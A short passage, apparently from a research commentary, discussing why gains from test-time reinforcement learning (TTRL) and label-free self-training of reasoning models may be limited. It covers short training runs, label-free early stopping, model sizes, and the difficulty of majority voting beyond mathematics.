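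The gains in TTRL fit this account because the runs were short, with ten passes over MATH-500 and 80 over the much smaller AIME. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests stopping early, but choosing when to stop without labels is the same model-selection problem as with image classifiers. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest gains were on mathematics, where a program can easily check whether two answers agree. A majority vote is much harder to define for an essay or a long piece of software.
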